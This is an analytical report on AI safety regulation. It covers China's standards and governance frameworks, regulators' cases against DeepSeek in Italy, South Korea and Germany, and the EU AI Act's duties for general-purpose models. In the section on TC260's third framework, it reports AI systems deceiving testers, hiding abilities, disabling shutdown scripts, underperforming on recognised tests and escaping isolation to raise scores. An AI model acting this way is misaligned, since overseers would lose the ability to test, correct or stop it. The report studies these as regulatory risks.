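1. The provider samples each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, it may not collect the data. It samples again afterwards, and may not train on a source that exceeds the same limit.
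2. The provider filters all its training data. Assessors then draw at least 4,000 items at random for each type of data (text, images, audio or video) and check them by hand. At least 96% must be acceptable. An automated check of at least a tenth of the data has to reach 98%.
3. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31.
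4. Two further banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, the other questions it should answer. The second bank has to include China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", which discourages developers from making a model avoid politics altogether.

A sample of 4,000 may look tiny next to a training set of trillions of words, but the precision of a random sample depends mostly on its own size. If 96% of the items are acceptable, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

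1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percentage points. The check is a reasonable way to estimate how much forbidden content is in the data.

The weakness is that the list of 31 risks does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Eight of the risks concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copyright infringement, seven concern the rights of other people, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. An assessor could perhaps place weapon instructions under the catch-all item for content that other laws prohibit, but no provider has to include such a question. According to Zhang and colleagues, the February 2024 document did tell providers to pay attention to self-replicating AI, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, all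 of which the 2025 list omits.

Adding dangerous capabilities to the list would not be enough, because a 90% pass mark allows one bad answer in ten. That may be acceptable for discriminatory remarks, where the harm builds up over many conversations, but a single correct answer about how to make a pathogen more contagious could be disastrous. A test for dangerous capabilities has to show whether the model can help at all, including when a determined user tries to get around its safeguards.

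It is also unclear how strictly regulators apply the standard. Its American translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### The Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials have addressed catastrophic risks mostly in non-binding documents. The most important is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which has had three editions. The first, published in September 2024, did not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance, as Outlook India reported. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the second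 edition's main changes as a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them.

The second edition also covered chemical, biological, nuclear and missile weapons, and placed more emphasis on open models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern in China about the abuse of open-source models, even though the country's best-known developers release their model weights for free.

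TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026. Like its predecessors, it came from a broad group, with research institutes and companies taking part under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which can then do the same. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will escape human control.

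The third edition describes risks much more specifically than the first. TC260 warns that a model may take permissions and resources it was not given, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse on tests they recognised, or broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve a score. The last example closely resembles the Hugging Face incident, though TC260 names no company. American and British safety researchers discuss the same concerns, and their inclusion in the framework is evidence that Beijing cares about more than censorship.

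TC260 also criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot fix every copy.

Other parts have no counterpart in a typical American safety policy. One item lists export controls by "individual countries", which cut off chips and software, among the security risks inherent in AI. OhmyNews considers this the most striking clause, and also points to entries on ideological security, cognitive warfare and cultural diversity. It concludes that American policy is concerned with technology escaping human control, while Chinese policy is concerned with technology escaping the order of state and society. This overstates the difference, because the framework also contains a lot about models escaping human control. But it does explain why Chinese officials can agree with Americans about rogue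 models and still regard American chip policy as a security risk.

### From guidance to binding rules

Guidance from TC260 can later turn into firmer rules, and this is happening first with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and two economic ministries issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents. Under the policy, developers are to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users are to keep the final decision. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Outlook India quoted Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, as saying it would be the first in the world.

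When the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central authorities quickly restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or production data. Zhang and colleagues take the episode as evidence that the existing system can respond to autonomous AI, though they note that the harm fell far short of a catastrophe.

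A general AI law is taking longer. The State Council, China's cabinet, has repeatedly indicated that one is being drafted, including in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, but the national legislature had not passed it when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in June 2026. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law under which providers would assess risks before and during deployment and maintain a system for managing them.

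The legislature's October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law includes a passage on AI risk monitoring and assessment, but the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirements in it. The government's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September, TC260 issued guidelines that sort AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, though the newsletter notes that they refer only briefly to frontier risks.

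### What the companies have promised

Chinese companies also make voluntary pledges, usually through industry bodies with ties to the state. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, ByteDance and the search company Baidu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to assess models before making them public, to keep testing them using methods such as red-teaming and alignment checks, and to fix the risks they find. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to assess the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. Five new companies signed the revised version, bringing the total across both versions to 22.

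These pledges to test are close to the first of the Seoul commitments, but outsiders have no published policy to check them against. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities without publishing the results. Only three of the 13 Chinese developers in a Concordia AI survey had published any risk evaluations.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a frontier safety policy is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which researchers at the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and at Concordia AI published in July 2025 as an example for developers. It uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a model that approaches one needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing it can lead the developer to restrict further development or release.

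The framework's thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. One biological red line is making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. The framework's tests for this include WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about dangerous biological knowledge. Developers would start assessing a model before training it, by predicting its abilities from the performance of smaller models, and continue after release. On paper, the framework is as complete as most of the American policies, but adopting it is voluntary.

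Two more recent pledges deal with agents. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance's cloud service Volcengine and 27 others signed a pact on how agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The broader Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development followed on 4 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. Its 20 founding organisations, led by a research institute of the industry ministry, include Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures. Some concern security, internal oversight and user protection, while others, such as connecting different companies' agents and speeding up their use in manufacturing, are industrial policy. The founders accepted oversight by industry associations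 and the public, which is weak supervision, and none of the eight measures specifies when a company must stop.

The World Internet Conference's Frontier AI report, published the same month, goes further. It calls for testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, whenever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. However, the report states that it does not represent the position of the companies whose staff contributed.

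### Compared with a frontier safety policy

Chinese documents contain every element of a frontier safety policy, from named dangers to tests and planned responses, but no binding one combines them.

| Instrument | Status | Names catastrophic risks? | What it requires of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures (2023) | binding | no | security assessment and filing for many public services |
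| GB/T 45654 (2025) | recommended, supports the filing | no | tests of data and answers against 31 risks |
| Governance Framework (2024 to 2026) | guidance | yes | nothing enforceable |
| Safety Commitments (2024, 2025) | voluntary | at most indirectly | testing, without published thresholds |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | example to follow | yes, with yellow and red lines | nothing unless a developer adopts it |
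| Agent convention (2026) | voluntary | no | eight general measures |

Zhang and colleagues want to close the gap by changing the existing registration process. Before offering a model to the public, a provider has to keep documents on its training data and monitoring plans, and the model has to pass the assessment of the 31 risks. They would add a frontier safety policy to the documents, which would set several thresholds above the current model's abilities and describe the safeguards planned for each. They would also add tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a suite of these tests. The state could let developers choose their own thresholds or prescribe safeguards itself.

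The plan is attractive because it needs no new authority. Providers already know the process, and the CAC can already withhold approval. It would also give Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI a reason to write the policies they promised at Seoul. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such policies work best against foreseeable and measurable dangers, and that companies may underreport what they find. Registration also applies only to public services. A developer seeking approval for a chatbot would have to write a policy, but a more powerful model kept for internal use would not be assessed. The mandatory rules would have to apply during training or before internal use to catch an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

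### Does China regulate more than the United States?

The Chinese government presents itself as more responsible than the United States. On 15 September 2026, after several prominent warnings from American AI researchers, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had kept improving its laws, ethics rules and other safeguards to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He pointed to the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He has a good case on binding national law, because China requires an assessment before the release of many public AI services, while the United States has no comprehensive federal AI regulation. Colville, who is critical of Chinese secrecy, also notes that the Trump administration largely lets American developers regulate themselves.

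The opposing view is that China regulates a great deal but focuses on the wrong risks. Zhang and colleagues cite two studies that reach this conclusion about the rules as a whole. One finds that the rules emphasise content safety over other kinds of risk, and the other that the government's primary concern is controlling information. The 31 risks support both findings. A model could pass every required question about socialist values and discrimination and still be able to help someone attack a power grid.

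Both descriptions are accurate, but they support different predictions. China's government is better prepared to stop a dangerous release at short notice, because it already has a regulator with the power to do so, while the leading American developers are better placed to notice the danger first, since their own policies commit them to test for it. Adding tests to a working approval system is probably easier than creating such a system. The CAC took only three months in 2023 to get from a public draft to the final Measures. But Beijing also has reasons not to add tests. The third edition of the governance framework calls promoting innovation the "first priority", and the government is pushing companies in every industry to adopt AI.

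Even if China adds the tests, other governments would have no way to know whether a Chinese developer had satisfied its regulator on biological weapons. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, everyone involved in assessments and inspections must protect state and commercial secrets, and nothing in the Measures requires them to publish the results.

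## 2025: DeepSeek's release and the first enforcement against a Chinese developer

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The company claimed that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the cost, and within days its app had passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app store. People around the world were using a chatbot whose maker had no office outside China and had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments. Foreign regulators had to find out what they could compel such a company to do. They used existing privacy and consumer law, so none of their cases tested a rule about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

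### What R1 changed

Before DeepSeek released R1, most people assumed that leading in AI took enormous spending and the most advanced chips, according to law professor Theodore Christakis's study *DeepSeek One Year Later*. If that was right, it made sense to govern frontier AI by regulating a few rich American companies. The White House took that approach in 2023, and American export controls on chips were supposed to slow down all Chinese developers.

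R1 put this approach in doubt. DeepSeek had trained it on H800s, chips that Nvidia had modified to comply with the export controls. The company said it spent $5.6 million on training over two months, while Western competitors typically spent hundreds of millions. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out nearly $589 billion of market value. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment.

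Parts of this first reaction did not last. R1 matched the best American models only briefly, if at all, and DeepSeek's chip shortage in November 2026 showed that chips still mattered despite efficient training. The $5.6 million figure also understated the cost of competing, because it covered training one model and left out staff, hardware and failed experiments.

DeepSeek, which had joined no Western pledge, had come within months of the frontier and published its model's weights. Several Chinese companies have been in the same position since.

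### Italy's block

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first to write to DeepSeek. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Under Article 3(2)(a), the GDPR binds a company established anywhere if it offers goods or services to people in the EU. The Garante had used the same law to ban ChatGPT in March 2023. It lifted that ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes.

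On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. According to Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from the Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it.

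The authority confirmed that the app was gone but found that the website still worked in Italy and that existing users could log in. On 30 January it concluded that DeepSeek was unquestionably offering its service to people in Italy and ordered it to stop processing their data immediately. The violations it listed included a privacy policy available only in English, the lack of a representative in the EU, and the storage of data in China without the required safeguards. Ignoring the order can lead to fines and a criminal penalty.

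The order had little apparent effect. DeepSeek had withdrawn the app before the order was issued, so any effect should have shown on the website. But on 10 December 2025, officials at another Italian authority typed "Ciao, come stai?" into the chatbot, and it replied. Christakis reports that the ban was still formally in force a year after it began. The Garante had convincingly answered DeepSeek's claim that European law did not apply, but it had no means of making the company comply.

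### Italy's consumer case

The officials who greeted the chatbot work for the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer protection authority. It had opened a case against DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek's only warnings were in English and told users that the output was "for reference only".

This time the company cooperated. It asked to see the file, attended a hearing in September and offered commitments, which it then revised twice. AGCM (2025) accepted them on 16 December. DeepSeek promised, within 90 days, to:

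- display a permanent banner in Italian telling users always to check the answers, with similar warnings on the registration page and in answers on medical, legal and financial questions;
- translate its terms of use into Italian and show them to anyone with an Italian internet address;
- work on reducing hallucinations, by filtering its training data, training the finished model further and letting it consult current sources.

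Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026) described the commitments as binding. On 30 April 2026, AGCM (2026) confirmed that the banners were in place and announced the outcome of parallel cases against France's Mistral and against Nova AI, which gives access to several chatbots. On this issue at least, AGCM treated a Chinese and a European developer much the same.

The two Italian cases were hard to reconcile. The data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, but the AGCM accepted permanent warnings for Italian users, whom DeepSeek could hardly serve without processing their data. A third authority, the communications regulator AGCom, argued that the case belonged to it because the chatbot worked as a search engine. The AGCM rejected this, partly because the chatbot can answer some questions, such as "how are you?", without a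 search.

DeepSeek probably responded differently to the two authorities largely because they asked for different things. A banner and a translation were easy to provide, although the AGCM noted that the Italian terms would be the first national version of the site. The Garante objected to the company's legal basis for using the data and to where it kept them, which are much harder to change.

### South Korea's suspension

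South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further with DeepSeek than any European authority. It made its first demand on 31 January 2025, according to Information Security Buzz. DeepSeek did not dispute that Korean law applied. Asia Business Daily's *Goh Hak-su, Head of the KBO Committee, "DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws"* reports that the company appointed a representative in the country and said it would comply, and that the commission recommended suspending the app while DeepSeek made improvements.

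The app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores on the evening of 15 February. Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek itself had paused the downloads while it worked with the authorities. The suspension affected only new downloads, and the website stayed open.

On 24 April the commission announced its finding that DeepSeek had sent user information and the text of prompts to companies in China and the United States without consent (Lee and Yim, 2025, *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*). It told the company to revise its data policies and delete the information it had mishandled. DeepSeek had already added an opt-out on 17 March, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user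 information* (2025). On 28 April it issued a revised privacy policy, including a Korean version, and downloads resumed after a ten-week suspension. DeepSeek had accepted only some of the commission's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

Christakis attributes this result to the commission's record of tough enforcement, which made the consequences of refusing credible. Another explanation is that the commission offered DeepSeek a way to resume service from the outset, whereas the Garante issued its order two days after its first letter. But the ChatGPT case had shown that an Italian ban could also be temporary, and DeepSeek did not pursue that option.

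### Berlin and the app stores

The Berlin data protection commissioner (BlnBDI) tried to act against DeepSeek through Apple and Google. Several German authorities had begun a joint investigation in February 2025. On 6 May, the commissioner gave DeepSeek three options: withdraw its app from the German stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so companies that send data there must provide their own safeguards. The commissioner considered that DeepSeek had not shown it provided them, given the Chinese authorities' extensive rights to data held by companies in China.

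DeepSeek refused. Matussek reported in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that the commissioner did not impose a fine because she could not have enforced it in China. Instead, on 27 June, she notified Apple and Google that the app was illegal content (BlnBDI, *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany*, 2025). The notices relied on Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform that receives such a notice must review it and decide what to do, but need not remove anything.

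Apple and Google both declined to block the app. The commissioner announced in her annual report, BlnBDI's *Jahresbericht 2025*, a formal complaint against the refusals under Article 20 of the same act, possibly followed by out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21. The German article *Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre* contrasted Apple's refusal with how quickly the company had removed apps in China when authorities there objected.

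The commissioner's legal argument also has critics. The GDPR's chapter on sending data abroad applies to a "transfer", and Christakis argues in IAPP's *DeepSeek and the China Data Question* that DeepSeek's app does not make one. Under guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, the chapter does not apply in an almost identical case, where a foreign company collects data directly from users in the EU. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements. The objection may not be decisive, because the commissioner says that DeepSeek passes the data on to Chinese companies that process it on DeepSeek's behalf. The Garante avoided the problem by objecting to storage in China under the GDPR's article on security.

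Christakis also argues, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*, that a non-binding notice makes Apple and Google the judges of a complicated privacy dispute. He would keep the GDPR's procedures for companies that cooperate or have a base in the EU. For other companies, an authority could issue a binding order under Article 9 of the Digital Services Act, which the recipient could challenge in court. This seems the better tool. Apple and Google are much easier to compel than DeepSeek because they have offices and large revenues in Europe, but the authority can compel them only with an order.

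### Where the leverage came from

App stores played a different role in each of the three privacy cases. DeepSeek withdrew its app from Korean stores as a step towards bringing it back. It also withdrew the app from Italian stores, then cited its absence as one reason Italian authorities had no jurisdiction over it. In Germany, DeepSeek kept the app in the stores, and the stores did not remove it. A regulator can therefore use an app store against an unwilling developer only if it can compel the store to act.

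The developer's wish to keep a market mattered more. DeepSeek offered its chatbot in Italy for free and without advertising, so it lost little revenue by leaving the app stores there. Companies with other products to sell abroad, such as Alibaba or Xiaomi, might respond differently.

Fines are a weak substitute when a company has no assets within a regulator's reach, and they may not hold up even when it does. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI, an American developer, €15 million over ChatGPT. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to an article on the news aggregator Feedbagel that cites MLex.

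Within two weeks of the Italian block, DeepSeek faced complaints, questions or public warnings in about ten other EU countries. Under this continued pressure, it appointed an EU representative in late May 2025, which the Garante had criticised it for lacking. Christakis calls DeepSeek's overall response to regulators "selective engagement", quick in South Korea and reluctant in Europe.

He also credits regulation with keeping DeepSeek's market share in the West low. That is hard to establish, because the app stayed available in Germany and many Europeans may have kept using ChatGPT or distrusted a Chinese service. Outside the West, regulators did little to slow DeepSeek down. Downloads worldwide rose by 960% in the nine months after R1, and Microsoft researchers put DeepSeek's market share at 56% in Belarus, 43% in Russia and between 11% and 18% across parts of Africa. The GDPR's reach abroad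 depends on companies wanting access to the European market, and a company growing like this elsewhere can do without Europe.

### Downloaded copies

All these measures concerned DeepSeek's own app and website. The Italian order applies to two DeepSeek companies and covers the data they process through their service. It does not apply to a firm in Milan that downloads R1's weights and runs the model on its own servers. Such a firm need not send any data to China, so local hosting solves the problem of Chinese servers more completely than any of the regulators did.

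It does not change the model. Cross-Border Data Forum's *DeepSeek* notes that security researchers have found weaknesses in the weights themselves, including susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and a tendency to follow the Chinese Communist Party's narratives. The Italian consumer commitments don't change copies that people have already downloaded either. The banner is part of DeepSeek's website, and a copy of R1 downloaded in January 2025 will hallucinate as often as it did then, however much DeepSeek improves its later models.

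Regulators can respond by regulating the companies that use DeepSeek's weights to offer services to the public, instead of DeepSeek itself. The Milan firm has an address, assets and its own duties under the GDPR, so regulators could collect a fine from it. The same is true of cloud companies, and of hosting companies such as Fireworks and Together, which offer other Chinese models from the United States. A host also has some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights.

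The US Department of Defense and NASA restricted their staff's use of DeepSeek, and Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada and several European countries barred it from government devices. These restrictions didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation, because governments can give orders to their own employees.

How well the approach works for everyone else depends on the harm. Privacy violations and misleading answers add up over many users, most of whom will choose a well-known app or a large host. Supervising the largest intermediaries will therefore prevent most of the damage, even though some private copies will go unsupervised. Intermediaries can test the model and put filters around it, but they cannot explain what data went into it because they did not train it.

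Catastrophic misuse is different because one user may be enough to cause it. Someone planning a cyberattack has good reason to avoid a host that monitors its customers and to run a private copy with the safeguards removed. The largest models need data-centre hardware, which most people would have to rent, so cloud companies could in principle notice the misuse. But the working Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported from GLM-5.3 cost roughly $1,000 each, and a bill that small is unlikely to attract attention. The customer can also rent machines in a country that does not require cloud companies to check for misuse.

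Intermediaries could therefore handle 99% of a model's use responsibly without affecting the most dangerous uses. Addressing those uses requires checks before the developer publishes the weights, and in 2025 the Chinese government was best placed to impose such checks on DeepSeek.

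## From August 2025: the EU AI Act and its code of practice

European regulators pursued DeepSeek under privacy and consumer law. Since 2 August 2025 the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has also imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, including duties about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Formally, a developer in Hangzhou or San Francisco has the same duties as one in Paris. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026, but it can do much more to some developers than to others.

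### Who counts as a provider

Article 2 applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established. Springlex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition of a provider, which applies "whether for payment or free of charge", so free downloads count. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as one way of placing it on the market, alongside offering it through an API or an app. DeepSeek told the Italian privacy authority that it had not entered the Italian market, an argument that would be even weaker under the AI Act because Europeans can download its models' weights.

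A developer can try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU from its licence. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model from June 2025, does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU but another company builds the model into a product for the EU market, the second company becomes the model's provider. It must then document the model, even though it did not train it and has probably never seen the training data.

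Providers from outside the EU have one duty that European ones do not. They must appoint an authorised representative established in the Union before placing a model on the market, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists and keeps a copy for the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can write to the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. This gives the regulator a contact in Europe, but the representative can be a law firm and need not hold any of the provider's money.

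### Systemic risk and the open-source exemption

The heaviest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission presumes that a model poses such a risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold it is now reviewing. A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and its number of users.

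Open-source models below the systemic-risk level are partly exempt. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the two documentation duties that their providers don't have to meet, and Article 54 also exempts those providers from appointing an EU representative. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a provider of an open model with systemic risk has the same duties as OpenAI.

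| Duty | Closed model, no systemic risk | Open-source model, no systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | yes | no | yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright policy | yes | yes | yes |
| Public summary of training content | yes | yes | yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is outside the EU | yes | no | yes |
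| Notification to the Commission | no | no | yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | no | no | yes |

Only some open-weight models qualify for the exemption. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and the Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require large companies to ask for permission.

DeepSeek fits the exemption well. Epoch AI estimates that the company trained DeepSeek-V3.2 with less than half the threshold amount of compute, and it published the weights under a permissive licence. Unless the Commission designates the model, DeepSeek must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, but it does not need a representative. A company in Paris that trained a closed model with the same compute would have more obligations. The rules differ because anyone can study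 an open model and the drafters wanted to encourage publication. But outsiders cannot learn a model's training methods or safety test results from its weights, and the exemption means developers do not have to provide the documents that would describe them.

Older models also have more time to comply. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules became enforceable in 2026 for new models but won't be until 2027 for models already on the market in August 2025. DeepSeek-R1, which prompted the European investigations, is one of these older models.

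### When a European company modifies a foreign model

Many European companies use foreign models without training any of their own. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts the companies that develop and use models into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. An integrator builds a model into a product without changing the model itself. A fine-tuner trains the model further, which changes its weights and can remove safeguards.

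The Commission's guidelines set a numerical test for when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself:

compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used to train the original.

If the company cannot find out how much compute was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold has duties only for its modification. For instance, it would document its own training data but not DeepSeek's.

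Hardly anyone will pass it. A third of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2 is 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual approximation a company would need

1.4 × 10²⁴ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.3 × 10¹² tokens,

or about six trillion. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. A company in Munich can therefore adapt a DeepSeek model to its own products, or strip out its refusals, without becoming the provider of anything under the rules for models. The only provider is still in Hangzhou.

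Other parts of the Act can still apply to the Munich company. If it offers a chatbot, it has to tell users they are talking to a machine. If its product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories, such as software that sorts job applications, further rules will apply, though amendments have postponed them to December 2027 or later.

Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its provider under Article 89. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a well-supported complaint can be the basis for an inquiry. European companies can therefore report a foreign developer that withholds documentation, unless the open-source exemption allows this.

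### The code of practice

The Act states its duties in general terms. For example, it requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and mitigate the risks, but leaves most of the method to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss stresses that it adds no obligations to those in the Act. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, with less paperwork than if it used its own method.

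The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters:

- The transparency chapter contains a form on which a provider records how it built its model and what the model is for.
- The copyright chapter describes a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including requests from rights holders to leave their works out of training.
- The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

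The code's third chapter comes closer than any other binding or semi-binding international practice to the promises made in Seoul. A signatory writes a framework that defines unacceptable levels of risk, and tests each model for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release. It must also file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

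The Seoul text relied on each company's home government, whereas under the code Mistral, Cohere and OpenAI all send their documents to the same office in Brussels, which can demand more if it finds them inadequate. Each company still sets its own risk levels, but the office can now compare them.

### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter alone. The Commission does not list the signatories by country. By headquarters they divide as follows:

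| Country | Signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow, WRITER; xAI (safety chapter only) |
| France | LINAGORA, Mistral, Pleias |
| Italy | Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb |
| Germany | Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs |
| Netherlands | Dweve |
| Canada | Cohere |
| Israel | Bria AI |
| Not classified | AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |

No developer from China, South Korea or the Gulf is on the list of signatories. Of the 15 leading non-US developers in this report's opening section, only Mistral and Cohere signed. Naver, Samsung, G42, TII, Z.ai and MiniMax had all signed the Seoul commitments but did not sign the code, which is backed by a regulator.

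That doesn't necessarily mean they wanted to avoid supervision. Most of the six sell few AI models in Europe, and a developer whose open model stays below the threshold gains little from signing because it has few duties to demonstrate compliance with. Chinese companies may also be reluctant to give a foreign government details of their models. These reasons don't explain Alibaba's case well, because it sells closed models through its cloud and Epoch AI's estimate of Qwen3-Max's training compute, which it acknowledges is speculative, is above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

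The best-known refusal to sign the code came from Meta, an American company. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI praised the code's safety chapter but called other parts harmful to innovation, and singled out copyright as overreach.

Both companies must still comply with the law. xAI must show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means", and Meta must do so for all its duties. DeepSeek and Alibaba must do the same for any duties that apply to their models. The Commission has suggested that non-signatories compare their measures with the code and explain any gaps, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. It can also consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a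 fine.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, with 38 additional staff to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

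The Commission used these powers within the month. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had demanded information from leading developers, but did not name them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

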